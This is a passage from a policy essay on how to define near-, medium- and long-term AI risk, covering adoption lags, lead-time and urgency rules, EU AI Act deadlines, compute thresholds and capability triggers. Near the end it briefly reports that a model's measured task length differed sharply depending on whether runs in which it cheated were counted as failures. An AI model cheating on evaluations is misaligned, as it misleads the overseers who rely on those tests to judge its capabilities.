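These models were partly outside human control if control means that a system stays within its limits. But they were under human control in the sense that people built them, gave them their tasks and started them, and we can explain each incident without supposing that a model had a will of its own. This second sense is closer to Parson and colleagues' wording, so the agents of 2026 still count as medium-term. Parson and colleagues warned that the practical extent of human control might be ambiguous.

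How much control people have over an AI is also a poor guide to its ability. By this definition, a superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owners would be medium-term, while a much weaker system that acted for itself would be long-term.

### Why effects can trail ability by years

Parson's lower border depends on what people use AI for, so AI could become capable of crossing it long before it actually does. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that such delays will be long. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet but expect it to take decades to transform the economy and society.

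Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. *Lab vs. Life*, a comparison of their essay with *AI 2027*, lists four. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way to train models. Companies turn it into products. People and firms choose to use them. Finally, organisations change their procedures, and laws and norms often have to change too. Better models speed up the first stage but may do little to speed up the last. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century although everyone can see the drawbacks.

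Their guide also distinguishes access from use. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but nearly a year after OpenAI had put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reported that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range follow from the same calculation:

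productivity gain = share of hours with AI × gain per hour with AI

The implied gain per hour is 25%. Even if a better model doubled it to 50%, the total gain would be at most 1.75 percentage points until people used AI for more of their work. The best argument for expecting a lag is that a large improvement in AI can have a small effect on the economy.

These figures predate the agents of 2026, and use has grown since. The World Internet Conference cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. In two European Union sectors (information and communication, and professional and technical services), more than 40% of firms with at least ten workers used AI in 2025. But a firm counts as a user even if only one department drafts emails with AI, so surveys like these measure the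 third stage and provide little evidence about the fourth. A new estimate of working hours would be better evidence.

Employment figures come closer to measuring an effect, but the cause is uncertain. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline, or 94%, while employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners. However, employers were also changing how they hired, and the bank could not separate the effect of AI from other causes.

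The main objection to a lag of decades is that AI could stop depending on the slow stages. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory, so progress doesn't have to wait for customers to reorganise their work. Scott Alexander, a co-author of that scenario, sees recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles are mostly outside the technology, so better technical design won't remove them, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity.

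The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only real disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs, which would leave no jobs for people. This doesn't adequately answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that AI may become very capable and still expect laws and organisations to slow it down. But it does identify a weakness in the comparison with electricity. Factories took a long time to reorganise around electric motors, which couldn't help with the reorganising. A sufficiently capable AI could help an organisation change, or run a new firm with no old habits to change.

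Some effects can also occur with very little adoption. Amodei writes that AI could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier, and that it now does most of the programming at the big AI companies. These companies make and understand the tool, and they need nobody's permission to use it. Criminals don't wait for permission either, and they can harm people whether or not those people have adopted AI. *The Velocity Gap* generalises this, claiming that benefits have to wait for institutions while harms move "at the speed of code".

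According to Amodei, a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. A drug that AI designs in 2027 would therefore reach patients in 2034 or 2035, unless regulators changed the process. But an AI that can find flaws in software could do damage within days. The lag between an AI gaining a capability and that capability having an effect has to be estimated separately for each effect, and a single system can have both near-term and long-term effects.

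### How urgency follows from lead time

Urgency seems to belong to the near term, since people usually deal with the closest problem first. But a distant problem can be more urgent than a close one if the remedy takes longer:

latest useful start = arrival date − lead time

The lead time runs from the decision to adopt a measure until the measure takes effect. The arrival date should be the date of the impact that the measure is meant to prevent, which may be well after developers build the system.

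Suppose one harm will begin in January 2029 and a software update that takes six months can prevent it. Work has to start by July 2028. Another harm will begin in January 2036, but preventing it requires an institution that takes ten years to set up, so work should have started by January 2026. In December 2026, the second harm is therefore more urgent, even though it will begin seven years after the first.

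Because the arrival date is uncertain, so is the date when preparation should start. The earlier hypothetical system has a 10% chance of existing by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2040. If a measure takes six years, someone planning for the median date can wait until 2034, while someone who wants to be ready for the 10% case should have started in 2023. The experts on Saeri's panel, who thought several kinds of catastrophe were possible within five years, would have good reason to plan for the early date.

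Work on a measure can also start too early. Parson and colleagues write that at first nobody knows enough about a new technology's effects to control them, and later too many people have an interest in leaving it alone. Amodei says this is why Anthropic did not ask for detailed safety rules in 2023 and 2024. The company thought such rules might impose useless duties and miss the real risks, so it supported laws that make developers disclose their tests. He now wants mandatory testing and worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. If the knowledge a measure needs will come only after the last date when work on it could usefully start, the best early step may be to shorten its lead time, for example by training inspectors before anyone has written the rules.

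Lead time isn't enough when today's decisions remain in force for years. Cryptographers face this problem with quantum computers, which may one day break the encryption that protects much of today's data. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed it as an inequality. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to change to new encryption and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old kind. There is a problem if:

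x + y > z

This is because people will keep using the old encryption until the changeover is complete, y years from now, and the last message sent that way has to stay secret for another x years. If the quantum computer arrives before then, an attacker who has kept a copy of that message can read it. With x = 0, the inequality becomes the simple lead-time rule.

The same reasoning applies to AI policy. A government might expect AI systems to be able to break into hospitals' medical pumps in five years, and want the pumps to withstand such attacks. A new purchasing standard would take two years to introduce, and hospitals keep a pump for ten. Under the simple rule, the government could start as late as the end of 2029, three years from now, but the standard would protect only new pumps. In Mosca's inequality, x is 10, y is 2 and z is 5, so x + y is 12, which is greater than z. Even if the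 government starts today, hospitals will buy the last unprotected pump at the end of 2028 and could still be using it in 2038, seven years after the attacks become possible.

If hospitals can update the software of old pumps within a year of the new standard, x falls to 1 and the total to 3, which leaves the government two years to spare. The government could also order hospitals to replace pumps early, which is expensive but possible. Cryptography has no equivalent option, because nobody can take back a message that an attacker has already copied.

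Models with downloadable weights are more like the messages, because the developer can't recall the weights once people have copied them. So x has no clear end, and the inequality holds however distant the threat is. Any check on what such a model could eventually help people do has to come before its release.

### Ranking risks by urgency and consequence

The World Internet Conference's report, published in November 2026, sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences rather than as near-term or long-term. Urgency is higher when harm already occurs often, spreads quickly and leaves little time to intervene. Consequences are greater when harm reaches more people, lasts longer and is harder to reverse. The ratings are qualitative, with no numerical thresholds, and lead to four kinds of response.

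| | Local effects | Widespread effects, often hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Contain the harm quickly, warn people and help those affected | Test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and keep the means to take over or reverse it |
| **Less urgent** | Routine checks and periodic review | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

Voice-cloning fraud fits the upper left, since each case hurts a few people but criminals can easily repeat it. Gradual changes in employment and education belong in the lower right. The upper right includes advances that could lead to superintelligence, although the report finds limited real-world exposure to catastrophic risks and describes their triggers as poorly understood. So a risk that most people would call long-term is among the most urgent, because safeguards should be in place before deployment.

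The scheme's weakness is that urgency combines how often harm occurs with how much time is left to intervene, and these can conflict. A common type of fraud may cause harm every day but leave plenty of time to improve the response, while a dangerous capability may have harmed nobody yet even though this year is the last chance to restrict it. Frequent harm is a reason to consider the damage done by waiting, but only the time left to intervene determines how late work can start and still be useful. The report gives no rule for weighing the two factors against each other.

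The Conference's placement of slow changes in the less urgent row is also somewhat doubtful, because it assumes that they leave a relatively long time to intervene. If AI erodes the expertise of cancer specialists, hospitals may need a decade to train replacements, and it could be too late to start by the time monitoring finds a clear decline.

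## Where do the dimensions disagree about the same AI system?

All six of Baum's dimensions would put AI systems in the same order if four assumptions held. The first is that AI gets more capable at a steady rate and each improvement is harder to build than the last. The second is that society adopts every new ability immediately. The third is that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. The fourth is that every protective measure has the same lead time.

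Suppose one AI system arrives in 2030 and another in 2040, and the 2030 system is easier to build and less capable. If people start using each system as soon as it arrives, the less capable one also has a milder effect on the society of its time. Forecasters are more certain about the 2030 system because it is closer. If every measure takes three years, work on measures for the 2030 system has to start by 2027, and for the 2040 system by 2037. The 2030 system therefore comes first on every scale, but its labels could still differ because each scale can have different cut-offs. It might be near-term by date and medium-term by capability.

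In practice, all four assumptions fail. In mathematics, for example, AI capability has grown unevenly. By autumn 2026, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), AI had solved 10 of the 49 open problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, five alone and five with people. The problems are sorted into four grades of importance. AI had solved one of the three problems in the top grade, "breakthrough", but only 2 of the 18 graded "solid result". These numbers are small, and important problems aren't always difficult, but if progress were steady, AI would probably have solved more of the lower-grade problems first. Progress also came in jumps. In May, mathematicians were discussing an AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which is about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. One of them wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that no previous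 AI proof had "come close to that". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six months later.

Adoption takes time even when a product works. Driverless taxis were already on the road in late 2024, but they provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland expected the share to reach only 2.2% in 2027, because companies have to expand city by city and comply with one regulation after another.

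The American B-52 bomber is a counterexample to the other two assumptions. The Air Force plans to fly it into the 2050s and is spending about $21 billion on upgrades, so it is fairly safe to predict that some B-52s will still be in service in 2045. The date of the new engines is much closer but has been harder to predict, and has slipped by more than three years, according to *B-52 Bomber* (2026), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office. Lead times vary as well. A company can change its chatbot for every user overnight, but each B-52 goes to a repair depot only about every four years, so a change that needs depot work takes about four years to reach all 76 aircraft.

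### Five cases on six dimensions

Sorting real cases requires cut-offs. The ones below are only illustrative, and they apply from the standpoint of December 2026.

| Dimension | Near-term | Medium-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In use by the end of 2031 | In use between 2032 and 2041 | In use after 2041 |
| Feasibility | Clear path with existing techniques | Needs a breakthrough | Needs several breakthroughs |
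| Certainty | We know that it can exist and what it will do | One of the two is in doubt | Both are in doubt |
| Capability | Does a narrow job that a trained person could do | Beats nearly all experts in one field | Human-level across most intellectual tasks |
| Impact | Changes little for most people | Changes the prospects of a large group | Transforms society |
| Urgency | Work has to start by the end of 2027 | Work has to start by the end of 2031 | Work can wait, or there is nothing to prepare |

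With these cut-offs, the five cases come out as follows.

| Case | Date | Feasibility | Certainty | Capability | Impact | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software in a B-52 | Near | Near | Medium | Near | Near | Near |
| AGI that arrives by 2029 | Near | Medium | Long | Long | Long | Near |
| Biased decision system | Near | Near | Medium | Near | Medium | Near |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Near | Near | Near | Medium | Near | Long |
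| AI prescribing in Utah | Near | Near | Medium | Near | Near | Near |

All five are near-term by date, so a definition based only on date would group a program that prescribes acne cream with AGI.

The B-52 case comes from Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, which imagines the Air Force installing today's algorithms in the bomber and leaving them there into the 2050s. Baum points out that in 2016 some US nuclear weapon systems still used 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. The case remains hypothetical. GAO lists 13 current upgrades to the B-52, including engines, radar, radios and a new missile, and describes none of them as AI. However, AI has been used to inspect B-52s from the outside. Air University's *307th bomb wing jets get innovative treatment* describes a 2024 demonstration in which a drone scanned two of the bombers and Boeing's software identified problem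 areas on their surfaces.

If the Air Force installed targeting software next year, the software would be near-term if classified by when its use begins, but long-term if classified by when its use ends. It could also outlast the plans for it, as the B-52 did after entering service in 1955 with a projected life of 20 years. The software would be only medium-term on certainty, because late in its life it would have to recognise vehicles nobody has designed yet. The urgency comes from depending on the supplier. GAO has found that some manufacturers of B-52 parts may no longer exist and that replacements can take years to obtain. An air force that wants to be able to correct its software in 2045 should therefore secure the code and the right to change it before signing the contract.

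A biased decision system can cause the opposite problem, because its effects may continue long after people stop using it. Prunkl and Whittlestone raised this possibility when they asked about lasting inequality. Suppose a university uses a scoring program in 2027 that wrongly rejects applicants from poor districts, and scraps it a year later. An 18-year-old it rejected won't reach 65 until 2074, and may earn less for much of that time. This takes very little capability, since a badly designed spreadsheet could make the same mistake. The university can find out within weeks whom the program rejects, but measuring the effect on lifetime earnings would take decades, and many other things would also affect those earnings. The case is urgent because each year the program is used, it rejects more people who won't be helped by switching it off later.

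AGI by 2029 has the widest spread of labels. Some forecasters think this date is likely, while the median expert on a large panel said 2050. If AGI arrives by 2029, it is near-term by date and long-term by capability. Its feasibility is medium-term as judged today because it may still need a breakthrough. The long-term rating for impact assumes that its makers release it and organisations use it widely. The most important disagreement in this row is about urgency. If governments need two years to train inspectors, they have to start by the end of 2027. But an official who hears only that AGI is "long-term" will probably conclude that the training can wait.

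People use achievements such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to judge how far AI has come, although the proof is not itself an AI system. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after its release. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent checking programs accepted the proof, and two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement.

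Mathematicians were sure of the Alpöge/Claude proof before they understood it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four checks that found no errors. He also offers a 265-page guide for human readers, which was still a working draft on 22 November and depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove. The proof is therefore near-term if certainty means how sure we are of something, as in Baum's list, but longer-term if it means how well people understand an issue, as in Prunkl and Whittlestone's.

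The date of the achievement depends on what counts as solving the problem. Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, recognises a solution only if it has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since then and mathematicians generally accept it. The institute therefore can't recognise the hypothesis as solved before late 2028. It took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved.

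The Riemann proof may count as a success for AI in one forecast and not in another. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2030 under Clay's rules. Experts and superforecasters both gave about a 20% chance. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) instead requires the AI to work on its own and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's guidance means that the Riemann proof would not settle the Metaculus question even after publication in a journal.

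The proof is long-term on urgency because it has changed little outside mathematics so far and nobody needs protection from it. The progress behind it is urgent for some people, however, such as students who have to choose a doctoral subject this winter. In July, Jacob Tsimerman, one of this year's Fields Medalists, predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that many younger researchers wonder whether a career in mathematics still makes sense.

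In a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. Choosing an acne cream takes little capability compared with what AI can do in mathematics, but permission to prescribe one without a visit is unusual. AI could probably have done the job some time before any state allowed it, so the date of a system's arrival can depend on the law as much as on the technology.

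The pilot's safeguards depend on the number of patients rather than on dates. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews every decision after it is made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Full review would last 50 weeks with 10 new patients a week, but only five weeks with 100. Faster uptake therefore makes oversight more urgent. Rare errors are also easy to miss among the first 500 patients. An error that harms one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of harming none of them.

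The prescribing AI and the bomber's software have the same six labels, although Utah could end its pilot next month and the Air Force might keep its software for 25 years. None of the six dimensions measures how long a system stays in use.

### Baum's mixed definition

Baum's own definition identifies near-term AI by a clear path to deployment and long-term AI by human-level intelligence. This matches the debate Baum was studying, in which presentists often emphasised feasibility and futurists capability. But a system can meet both criteria, only one, or neither, so there are four possible combinations and only three terms.

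| | Below human level | Human level or above |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear path** | Near-term | Near-term and long-term |
| **No clear path** | Medium-term | Long-term |

AGI with a clear path to being built would be both near-term, because of that path, and long-term, because of its capability. A robot that can tidy any stranger's kitchen would be medium-term if building it still required a breakthrough, since it would have no clear path and be less capable than AGI.

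If we reapply the definition each year, this overlap will occur when AGI arrives, because near-term AI includes everything that already exists. Baum avoids this by defining the terms from the standpoint of 2019–2020. Nobody had a clear path to AGI then, so AGI remains only long-term whenever it arrives. But this also fixes the near term at what was feasible in 2020, so a chatbot or coding agent that needed a later breakthrough would still be medium-term, even with millions of users.

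Baum also describes the medium term as the period between the near term and the long term. This period can disappear even if some medium-term systems, such as the kitchen robot, remain unbuilt. Suppose developers need until the end of 2031 to deploy everything that has a clear path today. If AGI arrives at the end of 2050, the medium term lasts 19 years. If it arrives at the end of 2029, the long term begins two years before the near term ends, so there is no medium term. Baum recognised that his definition could cause such "chronological blurring" and accepted it, partly because he thought the definition might match common usage.

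Defining all three terms by capability would prevent the overlap, since no system can be both below the lower cut-off and above the upper one. But a presentist couldn't use the labels to find out what developers can build now. The medium term might also be too short to plan for, because AI could pass both cut-offs within a year.

### Should we drop the terms, replace them or qualify them?

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) proposes abandoning the labels because AGI could arrive soon. He writes that as late as 2021 people tended to measure the time until a critical breakthrough in decades, but by 2024 they often measured it in single-digit years. He argues that calling an event long-term "invites confusion" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade.

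His argument doesn't depend on those experts being right, because even a modest chance of AGI by 2029 makes "long-term" a misleading name for it. The 2026 forecasts have strengthened his case. But he objects only to a name that suggests a distant date. It is still accurate to call a biased admissions program's effects long-term if they last almost fifty years, although writers who dropped the term could often say "lasting" instead.

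Häggström keeps the name "AI ethics" for work that tends to focus on present-day technology, including bias, deepfakes and privacy, and "AI safety" for work that focuses mainly on AI able to rival humanity for control. These names are useful for describing research communities but awkward for classifying systems. Utah's prescribing AI would belong to ethics because it is present-day technology, even though the main question about it is whether patients are safe. Häggström acknowledges that the boundaries are loose and that the overlap has become especially visible in research on large language models.

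Another option is to keep two categories but rename them. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan divide risks into "proximate" and "structural" ones, which differ partly in who can deal with them. A government can in principle address proximate risks, such as disinformation, surveillance and cybercrime, through its own laws and work with companies. Structural risks, such as the concentration of power and AI that pursues goals harmful to people, call for international cooperation. These labels are more useful to a minister than ones based on time because they suggest who has to act. They also helped the two researchers describe how African governments' AI strategies and speeches, when they mention safety, deal overwhelmingly with proximate risks.

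The old problem remains under the new names because they still divide risks partly by time. AGI by 2029 would be a structural risk but not a distant one. The biased admissions program would be a proximate risk because it already exists, but its effects would be hard to reverse, which is one mark of a structural risk. Iluobe and Selvan accept that the categories are not fully separate, since disinformation can weaken democratic oversight and so make it easier to concentrate power. They also write that dependence on foreign technology, which they count among the longer-term risks, is already growing.

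"Structural" also has an older meaning. Iluobe and Selvan take the word from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who used it in 2019 for risks that arise when AI changes incentives and the balance of power, as opposed to accidents and misuse. Under that scheme, an AI that pursues the wrong goals would arguably be an accident, but Iluobe and Selvan call it structural, so a reader who knows the older meaning could easily misunderstand them. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, their pair of terms is not an established distinction. Anyone who uses it therefore has to explain it, as with "near-term".

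Prunkl and Whittlestone would keep the terms but have researchers specify whether they mean current or much more advanced capabilities, and immediate or long-term impacts. They also ask researchers to state the beliefs behind their priorities, such as how fast they expect AI to improve. This works well for the admissions program, which has current capabilities and long-term impacts, but less well for early AGI, because there is no separate scale for when a system arrives. "Much more advanced capabilities" could still sound distant unless the speaker adds a date.

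Of the three remedies, this advice loses the least information, but it lacks the brevity that made the labels popular. With three ratings on each of six dimensions, there are 729 ways to describe a system. Most speakers need only one or two dimensions, but they won't all choose the same ones. One ministry might define its long-term AI spending by capability and another by how long the effects last. Each budget would be clear by itself, but a finance minister could not add them without counting some projects twice and leaving others out.

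## Which cut-offs suit engineers, policymakers, militaries and researchers?

Two ministries can have good reasons for defining long-term AI differently, because they make different decisions. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum remarks that what counts as near-term may differ for a programmer and a policymaker, but he doesn't work out the difference. One way to do so is to ask how long each decision takes and how long it lasts:

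planning horizon = time until the decision takes effect + time it stays in force

The first part is the lead time, which also determines how late work on a measure can start. The second part matters because a decision has to suit the AI that arrives while it is in force. Someone who plans over a shorter period may make a decision that stops working before anyone can replace it.

The rule also gives each decision its own cut-offs. AI that arrives before the decision takes effect is near-term and needs a quicker response. AI that arrives while the decision is in force is medium-term, and the decision has to allow for it. Anything later is long-term, and people can usually leave it to the next decision, unless that decision has a very long lead time.

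### How far ahead four decisions have to look

A team that builds an app on a commercial AI model can switch models within days or weeks. It will probably want to switch when a better one appears, and last winter Anthropic and OpenAI each took about three months to release one. The team's horizon is therefore about four months. If task length doubles every four months, it will double once in that time, so the team can test today's models and allow for a somewhat better one.

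Software for the B-52 bomber needs a much longer horizon. Software chosen today would reach the last aircraft around the end of 2030 and might stay in use until at least 2050, so the horizon is 24 years or more. At the same doubling rate, task length would double 72 times in 24 years, so the trend is useless as a forecast over that period. The Air Force can plan around the aircraft's retirement date, and it can shorten the horizon by replacing the software. If it installed a new version at every depot visit, each version would take about four years to reach the whole fleet and would then stay in use for about four more, so the horizon would be eight years.

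A law can need as long a horizon as a bomber. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in 2021. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the law will take full effect in August 2028, seven years after the proposal. It has no planned end, but an older law suggests how long it might last. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, mentions a 2006 machinery directive that the EU replaced with a 2023 regulation. If the AI Act also lasts 17 years, counting from 2028, the Commission was proposing rules in 2021 for the AI of 2045.

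Much of the AI Act doesn't depend on forecasting the AI of 2045, which nobody can do, because it classes many systems as high-risk by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. A program that sorts CVs is high-risk whatever technique it uses, so this part of the law can still apply after a good deal of technical change, though it can't cover a use that nobody thought of.

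Researchers need definitions that keep their meaning for as long as they want to compare results. The wording chosen in 2016 for Grace and colleagues' repeated survey had to last at least nine years, since the final paper on the latest round came out in October 2025. A fixed standard such as "machines that outdo human workers at every task" works for this because it doesn't change as the technology advances. A company's research programme can have a shorter horizon. OpenAI set its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 only about two and a half years in advance.

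| Decision | Takes effect after | Stays in force for | Planning horizon | Suitable basis for a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software team picks a model for its app | Days or weeks | About 3 months | About 4 months | Feasibility: what current models do reliably |
| The Air Force installs software in the B-52 | Up to 4 years | 20 years or more | At least 24 years | Date: when the aircraft retires |
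| The EU regulates high-risk AI | 7 years | Perhaps 17 years | About 24 years | Impact: what is at stake in each use |
| Researchers write questions for a repeated survey | Months | Over 8 years | At least 9 years | Capability: a fixed standard |

A new kind of AI system that arrives in 2032 would be long-term for the software team, which will have changed its app many times by then. It would be medium-term for the Air Force, which will still be using software it chooses today. It would be near-term for a legislature that starts work today on a law as slow as the AI Act, because the system will arrive before the law does.

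How long a decision will stay in force is the least certain part of the rule, because it depends on how easily somebody can change it. The EU took only eight months to amend the AI Act, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to July 2026. A provision that lawmakers are ready to revise that quickly doesn't have to suit the AI of 2045, as long as someone notices when it stops working and there is enough political agreement to change it.

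### What happened to the AI Act's dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added a ban.

| Rules | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The first eight bans, including one on social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
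| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law, so many companies were waiting for them. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from Europe's standards bodies, which then missed deadlines in April and August 2025. National governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

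The Commission had wanted to link the dates to the readiness of the standards. Its proposal of November 2025, described in AI Tech Connect's *EU AI Act delay*, would have let the rules for high-risk uses apply six months after the Commission found that the standards and other tools were ready, and the rules for products twelve months after. The proposal set December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates for the two sets of rules, whether or not the standards were ready.

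The final law kept the fixed dates and dropped the link. This probably made little difference, because the link would have mattered for high-risk uses only if the Commission had found the standards ready before June 2027. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. A fixed date is easier for companies to plan around. But if the other standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or the EU will have to postpone the rules again.

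Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules for much longer, with no definite end date. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The European Union wanted to give companies enough time to adapt, but the exemption also gives them a reason to release a product early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make it safer.

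Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only postponed the problem, because the law's demands on high-risk systems are excessive. A delay helps when more preparation is needed, but if she is right, the rules would still be bad even with the standards ready on time, and they would need to be amended.

The Council and the Parliament added the duties for general-purpose models after the Commission's 2021 proposal, yet these duties have applied since August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk rules will. They don't depend on standards, which the Commission had not requested by October 2026. Developers can follow a code of practice instead. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement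 powers. A legislator who wants a short lead time should therefore check how many other bodies have to finish their work first.

### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

The EU uses a capability cut-off for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. A model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Such capabilities are difficult to test for, so the law also sets a threshold for training computation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* counts a model as having them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication).

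Computing power is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after people have begun using it. Epoch AI calls computing power a useful proxy for ability, because models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, which gives the reasoning behind the rule, calls it only "one of the relevant approximations".

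The threshold fits the definition behind it less well than it once did. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve, but the threshold has stayed at 10²⁵. A model that passed it in 2023 was among the most advanced in the world, but one that only just passes it in 2026 may be far behind the leaders.

The number of models above the threshold will keep growing. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. They expected 45 to 148 models to exceed 10²⁶, so raising the threshold tenfold would exempt a little more than half. But Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in about a year and a half, and the new threshold would then be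 as outdated as the old one was when it was raised.

The AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary, which it can do without a new law. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that there is no formula for automatic updates, and cites a recommendation for a threshold of 10²⁶ with periodic reviews. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The 27 July version of the law still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

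A threshold based on training compute can also miss capable models. It counts the computing power used for the original training, for generating artificial training data and for later fine-tuning, but not the power a finished model uses to answer questions. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times and picks the best result. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold, in a model that uses more computing power on each answer.

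Raising the threshold would make this second problem worse. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but someone still has to judge the model's capabilities. The threshold works best for choosing which models officials should examine first. If it is used to define advanced AI, it needs frequent updating. It also relies on developers' own figures, which no regulator has an independent technical way to verify, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

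### Fixed dates and capability triggers

Unlike a legal timetable, an AI company's safety framework names a dangerous capability, such as giving a beginner real help with a biological weapon, and the company promises stronger protections once a model has it. Sarma and colleagues think this is the right approach to security, because such a model is dangerous as soon as it exists, even before anyone can buy it. Since the protections don't depend on a date, the framework can't become outdated just because progress is faster or slower than expected.

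It is hard to tell when a model has reached the capability. Anthropic was unsure about Claude Opus 4 and applied stricter protections because of that doubt, but another company might have waited before adding them. The answer can also depend heavily on a testing rule. METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's task length at 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and 71 hours when it left those runs out. If the trigger were 40 hours, the model would be well below it under the first rule and well above it under the second. Since a company usually writes its own framework and tests its own models, it can choose the rule that suits it.

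Benchmarks are especially poor triggers because they become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and most leading models have since scored too close together for the test to distinguish them well. Some of the progress may have come from models seeing the test during training, since GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time in one experiment.

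A trigger can also come too late. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a task length of 40 hours and the protection takes a year to build. If task length doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold during that year, so a trigger at 40 hours would bring protection only when AI had reached 320. The trigger has to be lower:

trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Here the trigger would be 5 hours. At that level AI is still far from dangerous, so it will be hard to persuade anyone that they have to act. A government that has already built the protection can set the trigger much closer to the dangerous level.

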